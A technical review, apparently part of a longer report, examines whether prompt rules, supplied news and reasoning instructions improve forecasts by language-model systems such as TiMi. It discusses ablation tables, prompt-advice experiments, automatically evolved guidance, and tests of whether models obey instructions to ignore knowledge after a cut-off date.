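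Schoenegger and colleagues tested abstention in forecasting on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions and no supplied news. One prompt told the models to give no forecast if they believed they could not forecast the question. Under this prompt, about 160 of 400 possible forecasts were missing, which was 38% of the 419 missing in the whole experiment. The forecasts the models did give had the same average Brier score as the control prompt's forecasts for the same questions. That comparison leaves out the questions on which the models abstained, so it cannot show whether they would have forecast those questions badly.

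## Do these rules lower the forecast error?

Lin and colleagues report that *TiMi* forecasts more accurately than PatchTST, the numerical model they built it on. But they never measure *TiMi*'s error with looser prompts or with none, so the improvement is not evidence that the rules help. Their other results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the numerical part of the system. The closest test of rules alone used a different system. Written guidance cut that system's error by about a quarter, apparently more through advice about numbers than through advice about news.

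### How the text steers the forecast

PatchTST cuts the recent history of a series into short overlapping stretches and passes each one through the same small sub-networks. *TiMi* replaces each sub-network with several alternatives, called experts. For each forecast, the language model processes a prompt that contains the rules and the text, and the average of its internal representations determines a weight for each expert. The few experts with the largest weights process every stretch of the series, and *TiMi* adds up their results in proportion to the weights.

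A parallel selection works the same way but starts from the series instead of the text. The output is the sum of both:

$$\sum_{i \in \tau_{\text{text}}} s_{i,\text{text}}\,\text{FFN}_i(h) \;+ \sum_{i \in \tau_{\text{series}}} s_{i,\text{series}}\,\text{FFN}_i(h)$$

Here $h$ is one stretch of the series, $\text{FFN}_i$ is expert $i$, $s$ stands for the weights and $\tau$ for the sets of chosen experts.

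Training determines the experts' roles. In a version with four series experts, strongly rising series mostly went to one expert and strongly falling series to another. Lin and colleagues show no such analysis for the text, so it is unclear whether a report answered with "decrease" leads to different experts than one answered with "increase".

The model's answer may not matter much. The formula for the average does not specify whether it covers the prompt, the answer or both, and if it covers the whole prompt, a one-word answer contributes very little. The rules come before the report in all three prompts, and in a language model of this kind a word's representation depends only on that word and the words before it. The words of the rules therefore have the same representations whatever report follows. Apart from their effect on the answer, the rules can make a difference only by changing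 how the model represents the report.

### How much of the gain comes from the text?

Adding the experts to PatchTST lowered the MSE by an average of 18.2% on six series from the *Time-MMD* dataset. That average leaves out the three series with the smallest gains (2%, 5% and 8%). Over all nine, the average gain is about 14%.

Lin and colleagues ran an ablation on five of the series, removing or replacing parts of the system. The five are chicken prices (Agriculture), gasoline prices (Energy), the share of influenza patients (Health), the unemployment rate (SocialGood) and travel volume (Traffic). The table gives the MSE, averaged over four forecast horizons.

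| Version | Agriculture | Energy | Health | SocialGood | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.242 | 0.288 | 1.252 | 1.293 | 0.173 |
| *TiMi* without the text part | 0.204 | 0.231 | 1.267 | 0.988 | 0.154 |
| *TiMi* without the series part | 0.200 | 0.251 | 1.255 | 0.892 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary experts instead of both | 0.231 | 0.264 | 1.268 | 0.958 | 0.162 |
| *TiMi* with a randomly initialised language model | 0.212 | 0.262 | 1.293 | 1.022 | 0.160 |
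| Full *TiMi* | 0.193 | 0.229 | 1.194 | 0.886 | 0.154 |

Without the text part, *TiMi* keeps about three quarters of its advantage over PatchTST on Agriculture and SocialGood, nearly all of it on Energy and all of it on Traffic. Health is the only dataset where the whole gain depends on the text. Ordinary experts, selected using the series alone, also produce about four fifths of the gain on SocialGood, so much of the benefit there may come from having more sub-networks.

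Some of the differences are too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Lin and colleagues ran the full system with three random seeds, which set the starting values for training. On Energy, the standard deviation was 0.004 to 0.006, depending on the horizon, while the text lowered the average MSE by only 0.002. The differences on Health (0.073) and SocialGood (0.102) are much larger than the standard deviations, which were at most 0.011 and 0.004 respectively. Agriculture lies in between, with a difference of 0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.010. Lin and colleagues don't report standard deviations for the version without text.

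On SocialGood the text lowered the MSE by 10% but the MAE by only 3%, which suggests that it helped mainly with a few large errors. Unemployment usually changes slowly, but it jumped to nearly 15% in April 2020. If the test period includes that month, as is likely for data that run to 2024, a few forecasts around it could account for most of the difference between the two reductions.

The comparison with a randomly initialised language model makes the text look more useful than it is. Lin and colleagues treat it as proof that the model's knowledge is essential, since Energy's MSE rises from 0.229 to 0.262 with the random model. But the random model did worse than no text on all five series, so most of that rise comes from adding a meaningless signal. Feeding proper text into the network through cross-attention, another standard method, also did worse than no text on every series except SocialGood.

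None of these versions keeps the text but removes the rules. The closest comparison is a plot of one influenza example, in which the forecast based on the original text missed a trend that *TiMi* captured. The example was hand-selected and has no error figures.

### A language model that cannot follow the rules

Lin and colleagues also replaced Qwen2.5-7B, their main language model, with two smaller ones, Qwen2.5-0.5B and GPT-2. GPT-2 gave a lower MSE than Qwen2.5-0.5B on four of eight series, a higher one on three and the same on one, even though it dates from 2019, was trained only to continue text and is unlikely to follow an instruction to choose exactly one of five phrases.

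If the system's accuracy depended on the language model following the rules, GPT-2 should have done clearly worse. The result fits better with a system that uses the language model as a rough encoder of text, so the instructions hardly matter. Qwen2.5-7B's MSE was about 7% lower than GPT-2's on average. Its ability to follow instructions could be the reason, but so could its greater knowledge or richer representations. Running Qwen2.5-7B on the same reports without the rules would help separate these explanations.

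Lin and colleagues conclude from the swap that text significantly improves forecasts, because all three models beat "the unimodal baseline" on average. That baseline is plain PatchTST, which lacks the series experts as well as the text part. With a small language model, the text part usually made *TiMi*'s forecasts worse. The error with GPT-2 was higher than without the text part on four of the five series in the ablation, and the error with Qwen2.5-0.5B was higher on all five.

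### What happens when the text changes

To test robustness, Lin and colleagues altered the reports in several ways. The table shows the MSE with 20% of the text altered.

| Text | Energy | SocialGood | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.229 | 0.886 | 1.194 |
| Typing errors | 0.234 | 0.887 | 1.240 |
| Irrelevant | 0.232 | 0.887 | 1.245 |
| Misleading | 0.235 | 0.888 | 1.282 |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 0.252 | 1.025 | 1.264 |
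| No text part | 0.231 | 0.988 | 1.267 |

If a system responds to meaning, its error should barely change when words are replaced with synonyms and should rise most when reports are misleading. On Energy and SocialGood, however, misleading text did little harm, while rewording raised the error above that of the version without text. The same pattern appeared to a lesser degree on Agriculture and Traffic. Lin and colleagues describe these results as evidence of strong robustness, but the results suggest that the system responds more to particular words than to what the reports mean.

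The rewording may have changed the meaning of the reports. Lin and colleagues used a program that swaps words automatically, and automatic synonyms are often wrong in context. For example, "crude" could become "vulgar" in a report on gasoline. The 20% may also refer to different things for rewording and for replacement. If the program changed a fifth of the words in every report but replaced only a fifth of the reports with irrelevant ones, rewording affected far more forecasts. This cannot be the full explanation if typing errors also affected every report, because they did much less damage than rewording.

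On SocialGood, removing the text part raised the MSE by 0.102. If that benefit came evenly from the content of the reports, making a fifth of them irrelevant should have raised the MSE by about 0.02, but it rose by only 0.001. Either the benefit depends on a few reports that happened to stay intact, or it comes from the extra experts rather than from what the reports contain.

On Health, by contrast, irrelevant text raised the error by 0.051, which is more than two thirds of the text's benefit, and misleading text was the most harmful change. This is the best sign in the study that *TiMi* uses the text's content. But typing errors in just 5% of the text raised the error by 0.042, so even on Health the system is sensitive to changes that a human reader would ignore.

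### The leakage check

To check for look-ahead bias, Lin and colleagues tested *TiMi* only on July 2023 to May 2024, because Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and could not have been trained on later data. But their main experiments use Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, after the data end, and they do not specify which model they used for the check. It covers a different system from the one in the main results if they used Llama 2, and if they used Qwen2.5, the training data may include the test months. The summaries in *Time-MMD* could also contain hindsight, because Llama 3, which wrote them, came out too late to rule it out.

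*TiMi* still beat PatchTST in these months, but mostly by less. The table gives the reduction in MSE compared with PatchTST.

| Series | Full test period | July 2023 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 20% | 4% |
| Climate | 11% | 0.5% |
| Economy | 8% | 5% |
| Energy | 20% | 7% |
| Health | 5% | 2% |
| Security | 15% | 8% |
| SocialGood | 31% | 4% |
| Traffic | 11% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 6% |

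Look-ahead bias would produce such a decline, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. About three quarters of the gain on SocialGood came from the numerical part, which cannot have memorized the news, so leakage through the text cannot explain the drop in the gain from 31% to 4%. A calmer period, with fewer large errors to correct, is a more plausible cause. Including *TiMi* without the text part in the check would give more information about the text's contribution.

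### Does text matter in similar systems?

The first doubts about such systems concerned ones that received little text beyond a fixed description. *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting* (Michaelsson and Nguyen, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Tan and colleagues showed that forecasters built around a pretrained language model did about as well when a randomly initialised network replaced it. Other researchers replaced the prompts of a GPT-2 system with random text and found no loss in performance. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) disputes the more general conclusion that language models bring no benefit, which it attributes to narrow tests, and reports gains in a study of 8 billion observations. This result concerns the value of the language model, which is a separate question from whether a news report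 improves the forecast.

The audit by Sridhar and colleagues did test reports, on the same dataset as *TiMi*, and found that three systems made no use of them. The dataset may be part of the cause, because reports from neighbouring dates had nearly identical encodings. *Does Text Actually Help?* (2026) finds the same insensitivity in two of these systems but attributes this to the series themselves, whose past values predict the future so well that the systems learn little from the text during training.

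Zhou, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Context Routing Help?*, put a number on that explanation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the latest value and the value to be forecast, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the series, then text can lower the MSE of the best straight-line forecast from the latest value by at most

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The measured correlation was 0.99 for gasoline prices, which leaves 2% of the variance for text to explain, 0.77 for Health, which leaves 41%, and 0.62 for SocialGood, which leaves 62%. *TiMi*'s text part lowered the MSE by 1% on gasoline, 6% on Health and 10% on SocialGood. The correlation falls as the horizon grows, so text could explain more of the variance in a forecast 48 weeks ahead. Still, gasoline, which Lin and colleagues use in the published example of their prompts, is a poor series for detecting a benefit from careful reading.

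Zhou and colleagues also tested MoME, a system much like *TiMi*, in which text adjusts the output of each expert. On Health, MSE was 44% lower with real reports than with one constant text in the same network, so the content of the text can matter in this kind of design. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the reports with a placeholder, the benefit fell to 26%, and when they replaced half or more, the result was 3–5% worse than with constant text. They infer that the network kept relying on text that was no longer reliable.

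The 44% is less impressive compared with a simple baseline. MoME's MSE on Health was 0.817 with the text pathway off and 0.399 with it on, but repeating the last observed value gave an MSE of 0.409. The text mostly made up for a numerical part that handled the series badly. When Zhou and colleagues added the last value to MoME's output, the text's contribution shrank by 77–93% on three datasets, though they treat these figures as an upper bound.

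Michaelsson and Nguyen's own experiment is more directly relevant to *TiMi*'s rules. They forecast hourly bicycle rentals with a language model whose weights stayed fixed, and compared four inputs: no text, a general description of the dataset, calendar details for the exact period, and the same details shuffled between periods. The general description helped little. Correct calendar details could improve the forecasts, more clearly with Qwen2.5-7B than with the 0.5B version. *TiMi*'s first principle, domain anchoring, is a general description of this kind, but it is also meant to guide how the model interprets a report, which the bicycle experiment did not test.

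Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, suspect that the texts in many datasets are not useful. They had a language model read both the past and the future of a series and write a plausible scenario to explain the change. For the test set, GPT-5.2 then forecast each series with and without the scenario, and the researchers kept only the scenarios that improved the forecast. On the 904 remaining cases, a forecaster trained on 7 million pairs of series and scenarios consistently beat Chronos, the numerical model it extends. Because the scenarios contain hindsight, this result shows what a model can do with informative text, not how informative real news is. But the forecaster also beat number-only models on an existing benchmark with real data.

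Real context can help too. In *Beyond Numerical Time Series*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 14 datasets with news, events, holidays and other context. The added context improved all four context-aware models they tested, and incorrect or mistimed context made them worse, so not all forecasters are insensitive to text. The insensitivity found on *Time-MMD* makes that dataset a weak test of prompt rules, because a rule about how to read the text cannot lower the error much if the forecaster barely uses the text.

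### Changing only the guidance

Most related experiments remove a whole component. *From Text to Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that turns text into fixed labels such as "mild rise" or "late", which cover the size and timing that *TiMi*'s five answers leave out. Removing the feature for a shift in the average level raised the MSE by 33% on a set of stock data. This result supports extracting the size of an effect, but the experiment did not compare the same prompt with and without a rule. *PMOA-TTS* (2025) deleted parts of a prompt for extracting dated events from medical case reports. Without key parts, the extracted events matched the reference less well, but the study did not measure forecasts.

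Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*. They kept the language model and the prompt template fixed and changed only a block of guidance of up to about 1,000 words. The forecaster, Llama-3.3-70B, received 96 past values, a background description and about eight to ten dated news items, and predicted the next 12 values. The series were daily commodity prices, daily exchange rates and weekly Google search interest.

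Another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the guidance by trial and error:

1. Llama forecast 16 past periods with the current guidance.
2. Claude received the news, the forecasts and the actual outcomes, and rewrote the guidance.
3. The researchers discarded any new version that did not beat the old one on the same periods.
4. They scored the survivors on a fixed set of other periods and chose among them.

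The final test used 249 forecasts starting between September 2025 and March 2026, long after Llama's training data ended in December 2023. The error measure is the mean absolute error (MAE) divided by the typical seasonal change of the series, so a score near 1 means the forecast is about as accurate as repeating the value from one season earlier.

| Forecaster | Commodities | Currencies | Search interest | All | All, news removed |
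|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no guidance | 0.802 | 1.178 | 1.274 | 1.043 | 1.162 |
| Llama, mainly numerical rules | 0.399 | 0.864 | 1.422 | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Llama, rules for screening news | 0.463 | 0.974 | 1.341 | 0.824 | 0.780 |
| TabPFN-TS-3, numbers only | 0.654 | 0.853 | 1.259 | 0.898 | – |

Written rules can lower the forecast error, by 26% for the mainly numerical set and 21% for the set that screens news. Both sets also beat the best of three time-series foundation models overall. The difference between the two sets is less certain. When the researchers repeated the procedure for the numerical rules with different random choices, the new rules scored 0.741 instead of 0.776.

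The screening rules target several errors that *TiMi*'s prompts do not address. They require the model to discard news that the series has already reacted to, to let conflicting items cancel out, and never to take the forecast level from a figure in an article. A single item, "however dramatic", may move the forecast by at most half of the series' typical seasonal change, while two or more independent, recent and quantified items that agree may move it by the full change.

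But the rules helped at least as much when there was no news to misread. With the news and background description removed, the numerical rules lowered the error by 35% and the screening rules by 33%, so preventing over-reading of news does not explain most of the gain. According to Mombaerts and colleagues, the model without guidance starts at a reasonable level and then invents a trend, and the rules help mainly by stopping this. Under the numerical rules, the model must keep daily prices nearly flat and base its forecasts of weekly searches on the same weeks of the previous year.

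News lowered the error by 10% when the model had no guidance, but made the forecasts slightly worse when it had either set of rules. The screening rules therefore did not make the news useful, although they include a long list of instructions about it. One reason may be that commodity and currency prices often reflect news before an article about it appears.

News was still useful while Claude was writing the rules. In a paired experiment, forecasts made with guidance written without the news had a 3.7% higher error than those made with guidance written with it. Both versions contained rules about news, but only the one based on real examples gave effect sizes that fitted the data, such as a 30–60% rise in searches for a topic during a major event. A developer who writes such limits by hand, without checking them against outcomes, may choose the wrong sizes.

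The experiment changed many rules at once, so it cannot show which ones mattered, and it had no control using neutral text of the same length. The benefit did carry over to Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored 1.043 without guidance and improved to 0.785 with the screening rules written for Llama.

Both sets of rules made Llama's forecasts worse in one area, search interest, because the researchers had developed the rules on data from 2024 and search patterns later changed. Four more rounds of rewriting on recent data fixed this but made the price forecasts slightly worse. Using the new guidance only for searches and the old numerical rules for everything else brought the overall score to 0.760.

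## Do instructions on how to reason make forecasts more accurate?

Specific guidance, such as the rule to keep daily prices nearly flat, helped Llama in Mombaerts and colleagues' experiment. Many forecasting prompts instead contain general advice, such as starting from base rates, watching for overconfidence, or revising the estimate with each piece of evidence. In 2025 Schoenegger and colleagues tested a wide range of this advice and found that most of it made almost no difference. Results for newer models are mostly similar, although keeping a structured record of the evidence has helped some of them.

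### Comparing advice with a plain prompt

The control prompt asked for a probability in a fixed format and gave no advice. Each of 37 other prompts added an instruction or changed the wording. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 yes-or-no questions under every prompt. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

For each question and language model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's, so a negative difference means the advice helped. They averaged the differences with a statistical model that allows for variation between questions and between language models. About two of the 37 comparisons would look significant by chance alone, so they also corrected for the number of tests. The table gives some of the results, along with how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

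| Prompt | Main instruction | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – | 13.4 |
| Frequency-based reasoning | Estimate how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Re-reading | Read the question again | −0.005 | 13.3 |
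| Overconfidence warning | Consider the uncertainties carefully | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Anchoring warning | Ignore initial values and assumptions | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the two large losses at the bottom are statistically significant. The p-values in the paper's main analysis appear to have been corrected twice. Correcting once gives 0.13 for frequency-based reasoning and 0.25 for base rate first, both still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

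The gains from base rates are also small. A model would improve its score by 0.014 if it lowered its forecast from 45% to 43.4% for an event that did not happen. A simpler analysis, also planned in advance, did find both base-rate prompts significantly better than the control. But it made nearly every prompt look about 0.005 better than the main analysis did, including the re-reading prompt, which only repeated the question. That prompt contains no forecasting advice, so it serves as a rough placebo, and the base-rate prompts scored only 0.006 to 0.010 better than it in either analysis.

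Part of that lead may come from leaning further toward "no". The two base-rate prompts lowered the average forecast from about 45% to 43%. This shift alone would improve the score by about 0.012 if 20% of the events happened, but would make almost no difference if 45% did. Lu and Zhang's calibrated prompt also stressed base rates, so its results have the same ambiguity.

The warning about overconfidence had little room to help because the models' forecasts were already close to 50%. The anchoring warning told models to focus on "the evidence provided", but the prompt contained no evidence and no misleading figure to anchor on. A 2026 study by Lou and Sun, which Jhang cites, offers more direct evidence. It found that anchoring in stronger GPT models persisted despite instructions to ignore the anchor. Allowing models to abstain did not improve the remaining forecasts either.

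### Why did Bayesian reasoning make forecasts worse?

In Bayesian reasoning, a forecaster starts with a prior probability and revises it according to how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of this procedure without carrying it out properly. The published averages support that explanation, because the Brier score can be written as

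$$\text{Brier} = 0.25 + \overline{(f-0.5)^2} - 2\,\overline{(f-0.5)(o-0.5)}$$

where $f$ is the forecast, $o$ is the outcome and a bar means the average over all questions. The first average measures how bold the forecasts are. The second measures how well they lean towards what happened. Bold forecasts therefore worsen the score unless they also lean the right way.

The Bayesian prompt raised the boldness term by about 0.027, which accounted for nearly all of its 0.030 loss. The models became bolder without getting better at telling which events would happen. Chain of thought also made them bolder, by about 0.017, but their forecasts leaned towards the right outcomes enough to more than offset this. With propose-evaluate-select, greater boldness accounted for less than half of the loss, and the rest came from forecasts that matched the outcomes less well.

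The prompt also required the models to update their estimates for each new piece of information, but they received no information beyond the question. They had to supply the evidence from memory, and a model can easily count several related facts as separate reasons to change its estimate.

### Combining the advice

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions, using the original four models plus OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined advice that had looked promising, and others came from earlier research or from prompt-writing tools made by OpenAI and Anthropic.

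None of the prompts improved the score significantly. The largest improvement, a change of −0.009, came from a prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, imagined scenarios and the question about 100 similar cases. The automatically written prompts changed the score by −0.004 to +0.006. One prompt made the score significantly worse, by +0.023, although superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) wrote it. With this prompt, the model had to invent related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and combine the odds.

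The combined prompts gained less than the sum of their separate gains in the earlier test. The base-rate-first and chain-of-thought prompts had each gained 0.011 alone but gained nothing together, and combining the two base-rate prompts gained 0.004. The researchers had chosen these prompts because they scored well among 37, so some had probably scored well by luck. The use of a different set of models may also have contributed to the smaller gains.

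Asking a model to criticise its own answer had also improved forecasts by only 0.004 in the original test. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) similarly reports that forecasts improved when three different models reviewed one another's work, but not when the reviewers were copies of the same model. A model probably repeats many of its original mistakes when it reviews its own forecast.

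All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The questions came without news, so the experiment tests advice about reasoning from general knowledge. A base-rate instruction might help more when the prompt includes a vivid article, or the article might sway the forecast so strongly that the instruction has little effect.

### Context and reasoning in number series

*Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting* (Yang, 2025) compared seven prompts for forecasting values with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The plainest prompt included the past values, their dates and what they measured, such as daily visitors to a place. The others added reasoning instructions to the same text. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) for some of these prompts. The household column is an average over forecasts one to six hours ahead, and the other columns are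 for the next day.

| Prompt | Visitors | Temperature | Electricity use | Household current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 6.63 | 6.15 | 412 | 3.45 |
| Step by step | 7.23 | 6.28 | 453 | 3.54 |
| Step by step, with a worked example | 7.62 | 5.37 | 383 | 3.74 |
| Split into trend, season and remainder | 7.38 | 5.84 | 410 | 3.72 |
| Split, with a worked example | 10.17 | 10.20 | 1,225 | 5.00 |

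No reasoning prompt made the forecasts more accurate on every series. The plain prompt was the most accurate for visitors and, narrowly, for household current. A worked example of step-by-step reasoning lowered the error by 13% for temperature and 7% for electricity use, but raised it by 15% for visitors.

The most detailed procedure reduced accuracy the most. It had the model forecast the trend, the seasonal pattern and the short-term variation separately, then add them up. The model often failed to subtract the trend before estimating the other parts, so it counted the same quantity more than once and produced forecasts two or three times too high. Chain of thought had also raised GPT-4o's error on electricity prices when the prompt contained no worked examples.

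Every prompt in Yang's comparison contained the context, so the comparison shows only that reasoning instructions added little to it. Yang concludes that context can matter more than reasoning, but measuring the value of the context would require a prompt with only the numbers.

### Newer models reading supplied text

The closest recent test of whether reasoning advice improves numerical forecasts from text is *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models study descriptions that researchers had registered before publishing their results. Most of the studies were randomised experiments, and the models forecast the size of each effect, such as the change in the percentage of visitors who buy something. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its reported training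 cutoff.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6 Astra had an MSE of 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Vivalt then tried one prompt requesting a structured comparison with relevant earlier research and another requesting a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently improved accuracy across the six models, which ranged from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra.

Small differences in error between prompts mean little here, because running the identical prompt again raised GPT-5.1's MSE by 10% and lowered Fable 5's by 8%. The newer models may also do much of what the advice recommends without being told. For example, every model except GPT-5.1 gave realistic ranges, with 75–83% of results falling inside the ranges meant to contain 80%. But a research plan is accurate, is about the right subject and contains no rumours to discount, so these results do not show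 whether a reminder about base rates would help with news.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a way of reasoning about search results in which the model had to update a short record after each search. The record contained its probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. Murphy scored 400 forecasts with the Brier Index, which is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}})$. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3, while GPT-5.4's fell from 71.2 to 70.8. Most of the gain was on prediction-market questions, where the prompt already contained the market's price. The gain may partly come from better searches, since the model also used the record to decide what to look up next.

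Murphy also tried replacing the model's own judgement with explicit Bayesian updating on 80 of the questions:

1. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not.
2. The program took the logarithm of the ratio between the two ratings, $\lambda_t$, after adding 0.5 to each to avoid dividing by zero.
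3. It added these values to the starting log-odds, reduced by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\text{logit}\, b_T = \text{logit}\, b_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t$$

Here $b_0$ is the starting probability and $b_T$ the final one. A factor $\alpha$ below 1 allows for search results that repeat one another and so should not each count as fresh evidence. The best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the model updated its record in words from the same evidence, even though Murphy chose $\alpha$ on the test questions themselves, which favours the explicit method. When the model rated evidence without considering the search query or earlier evidence, the forecasts were most accurate with $\alpha$ at only 0.05, where the program almost ignored its ratings. Correct arithmetic cannot repair the weakness, which lies in the model's estimates of how strong each piece of evidence is.

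One of Murphy's examples shows how news can displace a sound base rate. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted, without any special instruction, that attempts to rename places usually fail, and it gave 5%. It raised its forecast to 65% after finding the presidential order and the change on Google Maps. It gave weight to how slowly the site's map images change only when submitting its answer, which was 28%. The average of five runs was 57%, and the name did not appear in time.

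*Forecast-Dojo* also tested a notebook that the model kept from one forecast date to the next. The notebook improved the Brier scores of only six of 12 models, while tools for searching dated news and running calculations improved all 12. The tools lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.698 to 0.564, on a version of the score where equal probabilities would get 0.771. The prompt tells the model to consider base rates first, but the experiment did not test that instruction separately.

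A general warning about unreliable news has not been enough to protect forecasts either. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), a single fake article changed market forecasts even though the prompt included the usual size of price moves and the warning "Evidence may be incomplete or unreliable; weigh it critically." Every system received this warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced the fake article's effect.

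### Why general advice may have little effect

An instruction about reasoning can change what a model writes without changing how it arrives at its number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of EF-8B, a forecasting model. How much the forecast changed was only weakly related to how much the written reasoning changed (rank correlation 0.215). Random variation between answers weakens such a correlation, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

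Training seems able to make a model start from base rates more often. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a model explicitly started from a base rate in 9% of its answers before it was trained for forecasting and in 50% afterward. Its accuracy also improved, but the base rates may not be the reason, because training changed much else too.

Rewriting instructions automatically does not always improve forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used an evolutionary method to refine a prompt for forecasting events and found that this barely affected performance, whereas Mombaerts and colleagues' rewritten guidance cut the error by about a quarter. This may be because guidance for a few kinds of number series can include how far each usually moves, while few such facts apply across unrelated events.

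## Can an instruction stop a model from using what it remembers?

Researchers who test a forecasting model on past dates often try to prevent look-ahead bias by telling the model to ignore everything that happened after a cut-off date. In tests on economic data, models have not reliably followed this instruction. Leaving dates out of the input seems to have worked better in one study, but researchers can rule out recall of the outcome only by testing a model on events that happened after its training.

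Testing forecasts on past dates is tempting because new outcomes arrive slowly. US growth figures come out once a quarter, so a year after a model's release there are only four outcomes to score it against. Someone guessing high or low growth by coin flip would get all four right one time in sixteen.

### Recall of exact figures

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the values of economic series on given dates. For dates before its training data ended in October 2023, the model sometimes gave the S&P 500's exact level, and it recalled unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers found no recall for later dates.

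They then told the model to ignore all information after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. Growth exceeded that rate in about half of all quarters.

| Period of the forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Before the cut-off in the instruction | 97.6% |
| After that cut-off, but within the training data | 98.0% |
| After the training data ended | 40% |

The last figure can cover only a handful of quarters, too few to show that the model is worse than a coin flip. The first two figures are more informative. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have dropped after 2010, but it did not.

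A drop would not have proved obedience either. Researchers want to know what the model would forecast if its training had stopped at the cut-off, but they can observe only the model that went through all of its training:

$$\text{wanted: } \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t) \qquad\qquad \text{observed: } \delta_{\theta}(Q_t, P)$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's answer to a question $Q_t$ posed as of date $t$, $\theta$ denotes the model's actual parameters, $\theta_t$ denotes the parameters it would have if trained only on information up to $t$, and $P$ is the added instruction. Adding the instruction changes $P$ but not $\theta$. A poor forecast could mean that the model set its knowledge aside, or that it remembered the outcome and imitated a less informed forecaster.

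The same problem affects how a model interprets text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a housing article from 2007. A model trained only on earlier text might label it optimistic, while a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis might label it negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst who knew what happened next would answer differently. That knowledge would not change how the analyst copies a company's name from a report, but it would change their judgment of what the report implies for next year's prices.

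Systems such as *TiMi*, which use a language model's internal representations, may have this problem too. Lopez-Lira and colleagues encoded sentences that named an indicator and a date but left out the value, and the encodings helped predict inflation and unemployment. Part of this predictive power may come from the date alone, since both series change slowly and an encoding of "2020" also indicates which years are close to it.

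### The fake date tests

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test whether a model obeys such an instruction, using a method that doesn't rely on forecast accuracy. Their prompt opens with "IMPORTANT!!!" and forbids the model from using any knowledge about the world after a cut-off date, apart from the statistics in the prompt. It then gives the current date, the lower bound of the US central bank's interest rate, and the latest growth and inflation figures. The model has to explain and forecast one of these three statistics a year ahead.

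Each test compares two versions of the prompt that contain the same economic figures, for example an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. One version has the real date and the other has a date in 2030.

| | Knowledge allowed until | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test I | 15 May 2002 | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |
| Test II | 15 May 2005 | 15 May 2005 | 15 February 2030 |

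In Test I, a model that follows the instruction can use only the three figures and what it learned about the economy up to May 2002. These are the same in the 2005 and 2030 versions, so although individual forecasts will vary at random, their distribution should not depend on the stated date. A model that does not follow the instruction can also use what it remembers about 2005, but it has no memory of 2030.

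Test II moves the cut-off to the forecast date, which is how researchers normally use such prompts. The model is now allowed to use what it knows about early 2005, so a difference between the versions could come from this background rather than from later events. Eliseev and Seleznev call this effect context bias. It also makes tests on past dates misleading, because a model that forecasts the real future will not have such detailed memories of the current situation. If a model passes Test I but fails Test II, the failure would point to context bias, but if it fails both, Test II cannot separate the two biases.

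The researchers tested three open models from 2025: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025 and collected 100 forecasts for each date, version and quantity. That makes 16,000 forecasts per model and quantity in each test. For each date they measured the largest gap between the two distributions,

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{fake}}(x) \right|$$

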